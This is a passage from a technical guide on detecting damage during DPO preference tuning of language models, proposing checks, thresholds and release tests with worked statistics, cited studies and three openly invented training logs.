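Three probes are too few to represent logic, because one unusual question can determine the average. In Mistral at a beta of 0.01, a single format probe scored −4.48 and pulled its category's average below zero, although two of the other three format probes were positive. Benchmarks have much less of this noise, but they can fail in other ways. Pollanen's GSM8K test scored zero at one beta, and he treated the result as missing data. Mahadik and colleagues also found that benchmarks disagreed with one another in their Qwen3 runs.

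Comparing answers to the same questions before and after training makes a benchmark more sensitive. The difference between two independent GSM8K scores near 80 percent has a standard error of about 1.6 points. If only 8 percent of the answers change between correct and incorrect, a question-by-question comparison reduces that error to 0.8 points.

Harmon and colleagues use such comparisons to find losses that an average hides. If a model forgets 100 answers out of 1,000 and learns 100 others, its accuracy doesn't change. Some of these changes are lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. With $k$ options and accuracies $a_0$ before and $a_1$ after training, they estimate the share of questions that go from right to wrong by chance as

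$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a_0}{k-1}\,(1-a_1).$$

Some answers that go from right to wrong during training were lucky guesses, so losing them doesn't show a loss of capability. If a model scores 70 percent on 1,000 four-option questions both before and after training, and 100 answers go from right to wrong, luck alone would account for about 30 of them. This assumes that the questions on which the model guesses before training are unrelated to those on which it guesses afterwards. If it guesses afresh on the same 400 questions both times, luck would account for about 75. Testing the starting model twice with the same sampling settings shows how many answers change without any training.

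Probe scores are continuous, so they should move before accuracy does. Suppose the right answer to a two-option question starts 3 nats ahead of the wrong one, and training cuts its lead to 0.5 nats. Its probability falls from 95 to 62 percent, but the model still gets the question right. Pollanen's results don't test this prediction because he compared finished runs rather than successive checkpoints.

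Several thousand multiple-choice questions can be scored by the probabilities a model gives to the answer letters, without long generation. The same pass provides accuracy, the right answer's lead in probability, and calibration error. These questions can't test whether a model can finish a long calculation. Rescaling the letter probabilities to sum to one, as Xiao and colleagues did, also hides any probability that has moved to replies such as "Sorry, I don't know."

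## Which automated checks should run before deployment?

The most important checks compare the tuned model's answers with the SFT checkpoint's, both on general prompts and on separate tests of each skill users depend on. The logged curves take almost no computation and help an engineer decide when to sample answers, but no threshold on any of them reliably separates healthy runs from damaged ones.

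In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on questions about company filings, using a DPO loss that averages log-probabilities over tokens and adds an SFT term. The training code would have stopped a run if the loss became invalid or the reward margin passed 20. In eight runs with different random seeds, the margin ended between 6.1 and 7.7, so this check never stopped a run, and the chosen reward stayed close to zero. Yet the model's accuracy at sorting questions into five categories fell from 93.8 to 63.6 percent.

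| Signal | Damage it points to | Warning direction | Lead time shown | Cost | Known false alarms | Tested on new runs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair similarity (CHES score) | Both responses losing probability | High | Before the run | One scoring pass | General data with many acceptable answers | Yes, with mixed results |
| Chosen log-probability | Over-optimization | Far below past good runs | None | Already logged | Most healthy DPO runs | No threshold tested |
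| KL divergence | Over-optimization, forgetting | High | None | Scoring, or generation for reverse KL | Safe level differs between recipes | The pattern, but no limit |
| Top-10 mass and entropy | Predictions too narrow or too scattered | Either | None; entropy often turns when quality peaks | Scoring | Successful runs with sharper predictions | No |
| Hidden-state offset | Vocabulary well | One token's score rising far above the rest (dose above 1) | Up to 1,200 steps; the well token stood out early in seven of nine models | Scoring about 80 responses | One model that stayed fluent | No |
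| Repetition in samples | Loops | Up | None | Generation | Prompts on which the starting model already repeats itself | No threshold tested |
| Likelihood of samples under the starting model | Scattered text if low, loops if high | Either | None | Generation and scoring | Useful changes in style | No |
| Answer length | Padding or missing detail | Either | Visible within a tenth of an epoch | Generation | Useful detail | The drift, but no threshold |
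| Margin, accuracy and loss | Faulty labels, failure to learn | Flat | Early in the run | Already logged | Label smoothing | Yes, and they predict quality poorly |
| Capability tests | Lost skills | Down | Visible by step 20 of 180 | Scoring or generation | Correct answers in a new format | Yes, on six new seeds |

The last column shows whether anyone has tried the signal on runs other than those in which it was first found. Yuan did this for the capability tests, running two pilot seeds, then fixing the scoring rules and pass mark before running six more.

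### Thresholds and responses

The response to an alarm should depend on how reliable the signal is. Four responses cover most cases.

- *Log:* record the value and continue, sampling extra answers if it looks unusual.
- *Pause:* stop training, keep its state, and repeat the measurement on fresh samples.
- *Roll back:* return to the last checkpoint that passed and change the settings before continuing.
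- *Block:* withhold the model from release until someone has fixed the problem.

The best source for a threshold is a set of past runs that used the same loss, data source and model family and passed their release tests. The engineer sets the alarm at the most extreme value any of them reached. If a new healthy run is equally likely to rank anywhere among the $n$ past runs, it has a $1/(n+1)$ chance of exceeding them all and setting off a false alarm. Nine past runs give a false-alarm rate of 10 percent, and 19 give 5 percent.

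Running several checks at once makes a false alarm more likely. If eight independent checks each have a 5 percent false-alarm rate, 34 percent of healthy runs will set off at least one. Weak signals should therefore trigger only extra sampling. Repeating a measurement on fresh samples removes false alarms caused by sampling noise, but not those caused by a real but harmless change.

A team without past runs can use the starting model as its baseline. Suppose 2 percent of the starting model's answers are repetitive and the engineer samples 256 answers at each checkpoint. About five should be repetitive, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{256\times0.02\times0.98}$, or 2.2. An alarm set three standard deviations above the average goes off at 12 repetitive answers. Sampling noise alone will rarely trigger it, but a healthy run still may.

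Numerical precision has to match as well. Yuan trained with the model's weights compressed to 4 bits and measured an average margin of 7.1 on the training pairs, but the same adapters on uncompressed weights gave a margin of 3.0. A limit copied from one set-up to the other would therefore be wrong by a factor of 2.4.

In the practitioner's guide mentioned earlier, von Csefalvay recommends investigating if the average answer length moves more than 30 percent from the SFT model's, or if its variance moves more than 50 percent. The guide's sample code also warns when KL, summed over the tokens of an answer, passes 0.5. The guide gives no data for any of these thresholds. The KL warning would go off in successful DPO runs, since the better of Kruzhilov's two runs reached about 56 nats over a 200-token answer.

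The alarm might not go off at all. The sample code looks for KL and length under names that reinforcement-learning trainers use. Hugging Face's list of metrics for its DPO trainer contains none of those names, so neither check would produce a warning on a default DPO run. Before relying on an alarm, an engineer should test it on the log of a failed run and confirm that it fires.

### Before training

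| Check | Computation | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair similarity | Rank 5,000 pairs by length-normalized CHES score and read the top 50 | 10 near-duplicates | Pause, then filter the data or sample more varied answers |
| Length gap | Chosen length minus rejected length for each pair | 100 tokens | Drop the pair or add a length penalty |
| Formatting | Share of chosen and rejected responses with lists, headings or code | A difference of 10 percentage points | Log, and track the same feature in samples |
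| End tokens | Inspect the tokens the trainer receives | Any complete response without an end token | Pause until fixed |
| Trial run | Train for the first 10 percent of steps, then run the sampling checks | As during training | Change the settings |

These thresholds are all unvalidated proposals. The 100-token limit comes from the Olmo 3 team's chat data, where the team used it to shorten answers, not to predict damage.

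Answers nearly doubled in length in Park and colleagues' dialogue run, even though the dataset had a small length gap. The gap is therefore more useful for deciding how closely to track length during the run than for ruling out a length problem beforehand.

The formatting check can also suggest which skills to test. In 447 of Yuan's 647 pairs, the chosen response was an analysis of about 200 words, and the rejected one was a shortened version without numbers or dates. The skill that declined most was answering with only a category label, which was missing from the pairs. Yuan suspects that the contrast in style contributed, but three tasks are too few to establish this. Extracting three fields from a filing was also missing from the pairs, yet that skill barely declined. An engineer therefore can't infer a loss from the data alone and has to test each skill.

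The checks should compare token sequences directly, because configuration files can differ without changing the tokens, or match while the templates differ. Yuan's SFT and DPO models had different tokenizer settings, so Yuan compared the token sequences for all 6,024 training and test strings and found them identical.

The trial run should use the full run's learning-rate schedule, since a schedule compressed into fewer steps would behave differently. The trial can catch early damage, such as the growth in length in Park and colleagues' run. It can't rule out late collapse, because some of Li and colleagues' models collapsed only after three or six times the usual budget. A longer trial, covering 20 to 30 percent of training, can also help narrow the choice of settings.

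### During training

| Check | Computation | Alarm level | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen and rejected log-probabilities | Average per token on 500 held-out pairs | Outside the range of past healthy runs | Log and sample |
| KL divergence | Forward KL on stored answers from the starting model | Twice the KL at a pilot run's best checkpoint | Pause |
| Top-10 mass and entropy | Average over the same held-out responses | Outside the past range, in either direction | Log and sample |
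| Repetition | Repeated 4-grams, and answers that reach the token limit, on 256 fixed prompts | Three standard deviations above the starting model | Pause, and roll back if fresh samples agree |
| Length | Median and 90th percentile of the same answers | 30 percent from the SFT checkpoint | Pause and read samples |
| Likelihood under the starting model | Average negative log-probability per token of the same answers | Outside the past range, in either direction | Pause and read samples |
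| Skill tests | 100 to 200 questions per skill, compared with the starting model's answers | A drop of three standard errors | Roll back if a repeat agrees |

Nobody has validated these alarm levels either. The KL limit follows from the curve fitted to over-optimized runs, the length limit extends von Csefalvay's rule of thumb to the median and 90th-percentile lengths, and the rest are proposals.

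The scoring checks can run every one or two percent of training. Sampling can run at 2, 5 and 10 percent and then every 10 percent, for 12 rounds in all. At 300 tokens per answer, this generates about 0.9 million tokens. The trainer should save a checkpoint at each round so that the run can be rolled back.

Hugging Face's trainer records its usual metrics on held-out pairs if the user supplies the pairs and turns on evaluation. It also accepts callbacks, functions that run at set points during training, which an engineer can use to generate and score answers. The trainer can also update the reference model during the run. The rewards then no longer measure movement from the starting model, so the checks need a separate, fixed copy of it.

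The skill tests should score whether an answer is right as well as whether its format is valid. The table shows how Yuan's models did on the sorting task, averaged over eight seeds.

| Point in training | Correct | Invalid category | Valid but wrong category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 20 | 85.2% | 0.1% | 14.8% |
| Steps 84–98 | 58.7% | 19.6% | 21.7% |
| Steps 112–138 | 62.6% | 13.3% | 24.1% |
| Step 180 | 63.6% | 10.6% | 25.8% |

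By step 20, accuracy had already dropped 8.6 points below the SFT checkpoint, but a format check would have missed this because almost every answer was still a valid category. Later the models began to output nonexistent categories such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2". As these became rarer, accuracy partly recovered, even though the share of valid but wrong answers kept growing.

A rougher version of the same test measures the log-probability of the correct answers without generating text. Between the SFT checkpoint and the end of training, this fell by 1.47 nats per token on the sorting task, 1.04 on tool calls and 0.15 on extraction. Accuracy fell by 30.2, 3.5 and 0.6 points, respectively. Both measures rank the tasks in the same order, but sorting lost far more accuracy than tool calls despite a similar fall in log-probability. A large fall in log-probability is therefore a reason to run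 the full test, but it doesn't show how much accuracy has been lost.

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a search agent trained with online reinforcement learning whose number of search and reading steps per task jumped about 15 training steps before its reward fell. Verma's rule of thumb is to save a checkpoint and intervene when that number passes 1.5 times its baseline. The evidence comes from four runs of one unsuccessful method, and one of those runs ran out of memory. An online trainer can record such behavior with almost no extra computation because it already generates answers at every step, but an offline run needs separate sampling. Nobody has shown that a 15-step lead would carry over to offline runs.

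### Three invented training logs

The numbers in these three logs are invented. In each, beta is 0.1, the held-out responses average 200 tokens, and the engineer samples 256 answers at each checkpoint. The chosen and rejected columns give log-probability per token. "Cost" is the average negative log-probability per token of the model's own answers under the starting model. It ranged from 0.85 to 1.05 in the team's past healthy DPO runs. The repetition alarm goes off at 12 answers, or 4.7 percent, and the length alarm goes off below 126 or above 234 tokens.

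**Invented log 1: healthy, with falling likelihoods**

| Step | Chosen | Rejected | Margin | Repetitive answers | Median length | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | −1.05 | 0 | 2% | 180 | 0.90 |
| 100 | −1.03 | −1.10 | 0.4 | 2% | 183 | 0.91 |
| 500 | −1.11 | −1.27 | 2.2 | 3% | 190 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | −1.15 | −1.35 | 3.0 | 2% | 192 | 0.96 |

The log-probability of the average chosen response has fallen by 30 nats, which makes the response about ten trillion times less likely than before. But the fall is typical of the team's past runs, and the sampled answers have barely changed in repetition, length or cost. The team should log the fall and continue to the release tests.

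**Invented log 2: collapsing**

| Step | Chosen | Rejected | Margin | Repetitive answers | Median length | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | −1.05 | 0 | 2% | 180 | 0.90 |
| 250 | −1.6 | −4.1 | 0.2 | 2% | 178 | 0.94 |
| 500 | −3.0 | −14.0 | 1.1 | 4% | 171 | 1.12 |
| 750 | −9.0 | −32.0 | 2.3 | 71% | 1,024 | 0.41 |
| 1,000 | −14.0 | −42.0 | 2.8 | 98% | 1,024 | 0.22 |

In this run, someone switched the loss from summing log-probabilities to averaging them without changing beta. The final margin of 2.8 is close to the healthy run's. At step 250, the rejected log-probability is already far outside the past range, which triggers extra sampling, but the samples look normal. At step 500, the cost crosses its upper limit while repetition is still below its alarm level. The engineer pauses the run, finds the changed setting and restarts from the beginning because the mistake affected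 every step. If the run had continued, the cost would have dropped below its lower limit as the model began repeating itself.

**Invented log 3: growing wordy**

| Step | Chosen | Rejected | Margin | Repetitive answers | Median length | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | −1.05 | 0 | 2% | 180 | 0.90 |
| 100 | −1.01 | −1.09 | 0.6 | 2% | 290 | 0.91 |
| 500 | −1.06 | −1.22 | 2.2 | 3% | 345 | 0.93 |
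| 1,000 | −1.08 | −1.27 | 2.8 | 3% | 360 | 0.94 |

Only the length check sets off an alarm, at step 100, when the median answer is 61 percent longer than at the start. The engineer pauses the run and has a judge compare the answers with shortened versions. If the extra length is padding, the team can restart with a length penalty. If it adds useful detail, the run can continue with a higher limit.

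### A measured rate of looping output

Few projects publish how often their models loop before and after DPO. *DharmaOCR* (Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) reports these rates for five models that transcribe scanned documents in Brazilian Portuguese. It counts outputs as degenerate if they reached the 8,192-token limit and contained repeated n-grams. After SFT, the team trained each model with DPO on 49,170 pairs, keeping looping outputs as rejected responses wherever possible.

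The test set had 496 pages, so the published percentages represent small numbers of pages. The quality score averages two measures of how closely a transcription matches the correct text, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Model | Looping pages after SFT | Looping pages after DPO | Quality after SFT | Quality after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| olmOCR-2-7B | 5 | 2 or 3 | 0.928 | 0.927 |
| Nanonets-OCR2-3B | 8 | 1 | 0.917 | 0.921 |
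| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8 | 5 | 0.904 | 0.906 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 16 | 7 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 80 | 20 | 0.640 | 0.654 |

The rate fell by 59.4 percent on average. The paper gives two final rates for olmOCR, 0.40 and 0.60 percent, and the average uses the higher one. A fall from eight pages to five could easily be due to chance, but the rate fell in all five models, and Gemma's drop is large. So preference tuning can reduce looping when the rejected responses contain it.

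A lower looping rate doesn't guarantee a better model. The smaller Qwen model looped on fewer than half as many pages after DPO, but its quality score fell by 0.026. The definition of looping excludes loops that end before the token limit and text that is scattered but not repetitive.

Even a low rate of looping answers matters in use, because each one occupies the processor until it reaches the token limit. Cardoso and colleagues estimate that replacing looping answers with ones of average length would cut total processing time by more than 42 percent in some scenarios.

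The number of test prompts limits how low a loop rate a team can demonstrate. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no loops in $n$ answers is $(1-p)^n$, which is about 5 percent when $p=3/n$. Seeing no loops in 300 answers therefore rules out rates above about 1 percent, and ruling out rates above 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 answers.

### Before release

| Check | Computation | Pass mark | Response to failure |
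|---|---|---|---|
| Chat quality | Win rate over the SFT checkpoint on several benchmarks, with two judges and a correction for length | Lower end of the 90 percent interval above 50 percent | Block, and test earlier checkpoints |
| Each capability | Accuracy compared with the SFT checkpoint, question by question | Lower end of the interval above −5 points | Block |
| Refusals | Share of unsafe requests refused and of harmless requests answered | The same, for both shares | Block |
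| Looping | Share of answers that loop on typical user prompts | Upper limit below 1 percent | Block |
| Stability | Borderline tests repeated on at least three training seeds | Every seed passes | Block the recipe, and test more seeds |

These pass marks are unvalidated proposals. The five-point limit for capabilities comes from Yuan, who chose it by judgment before the main runs. A team should set a stricter limit where errors have serious consequences.

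The capability test requires evidence that any loss is small. A test that merely finds "no significant difference" can pass a damaged model if it has too few questions. Let $b$ be the share of questions that go from right to wrong, $c$ the share that go from wrong to right, and $n$ the number of questions. The change in accuracy is $d=c-b$, and the lower end of its 90 percent interval is

$$d - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{b+c-d^2}{n}}.$$

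Suppose that after tuning, a model gets 5 percent of the questions wrong that it used to get right, and 3 percent right that it used to get wrong, for a net change of −2 points. With 1,000 questions, the lower end of the confidence interval is −3.5 points, so the model passes a five-point limit. With 160 questions, the lower end is −5.7 points, and the same model fails because the test can't rule out a loss of more than five points.

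Yuan used a two-sided version of this test, with 160 questions per task, and also required nearly every seed to stay within five points.

| Task | SFT accuracy | Accuracy after DPO | 90% interval for the change (points) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting three fields | 97.5% | 97.0% | −1.8 to +0.9 | Passed |
| Writing tool calls | 98.8% | 95.2% | −5.3 to −2.0 | Not shown to be safe |
| Sorting into categories | 93.8% | 63.6% | −34.9 to −25.5 | Failed |

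The average loss on tool calls was only 3.5 points, so a rule based on the average alone would not have flagged it. An average over all three tasks would have shown a loss of 11 points but hidden that nearly all of it came from one task.

A scoring rule can also produce a false alarm. Midway through training, the extraction models often changed how they wrote section names, such as "1" instead of "Item 1". Their accuracy was 61.6 percent under exact matching, but 98.8 percent when Yuan treated the two forms as equal. An engineer should read a sample of the failed answers before rolling back. But if other software depends on the exact form, the change is a real fault.

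Refusals need their own test because a chat benchmark may contain no unsafe requests. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, DPO cut Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate by more than half, even though the training was meant to raise it. Testing harmless requests as well catches models that refuse too much. If 8 percent of outcomes change across 450 unsafe requests, the confidence interval for the change in refusal rate extends about 2.2 points on either side, which is narrow enough to confirm that a small measured drop is within the five-point limit.

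The number of seeds a team needs depends on the model. Final accuracy on Yuan's sorting task ranged from 48.8 to 76.9 percent across eight seeds, so one run was enough to reveal serious damage but not to measure its typical size. Pollanen found that, at the same beta, the variance in logic scores across seeds was 27 times as high for Mistral-7B as for LLaMA-2-7B. Extra seeds show whether a recipe is dependable, but the checkpoint chosen for deployment still has to pass every test. A team that picks the seed with the best test scores should confirm the choice on new questions, because the top score is partly luck.

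### How published recipes choose checkpoints

According to Mahadik and colleagues, open post-training recipes such as Tulu 3, Olmo 3 and Hugging Face's *Smol Training Playbook* often use a fixed suite of capability benchmarks to help choose settings. They advise selecting a conversational model on several chat benchmarks, checking each capability benchmark for losses, and adding human assessment before important deployments if two judges rank the candidates differently.

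The Olmo 3 team used both benchmark scores and a reading of sampled answers to choose its length filter. Cardoso and colleagues evaluated and saved checkpoints several times per epoch, and chose their final DPO settings by balancing a stable loss against benchmark performance. They also measured looping, and found that the settings with the best quality score did not always produce the fewest loops. Their uncompressed 7-billion-parameter model scored higher on quality than the 3-billion-parameter Nanonets model (0.927 against 0.921) but looped more often.
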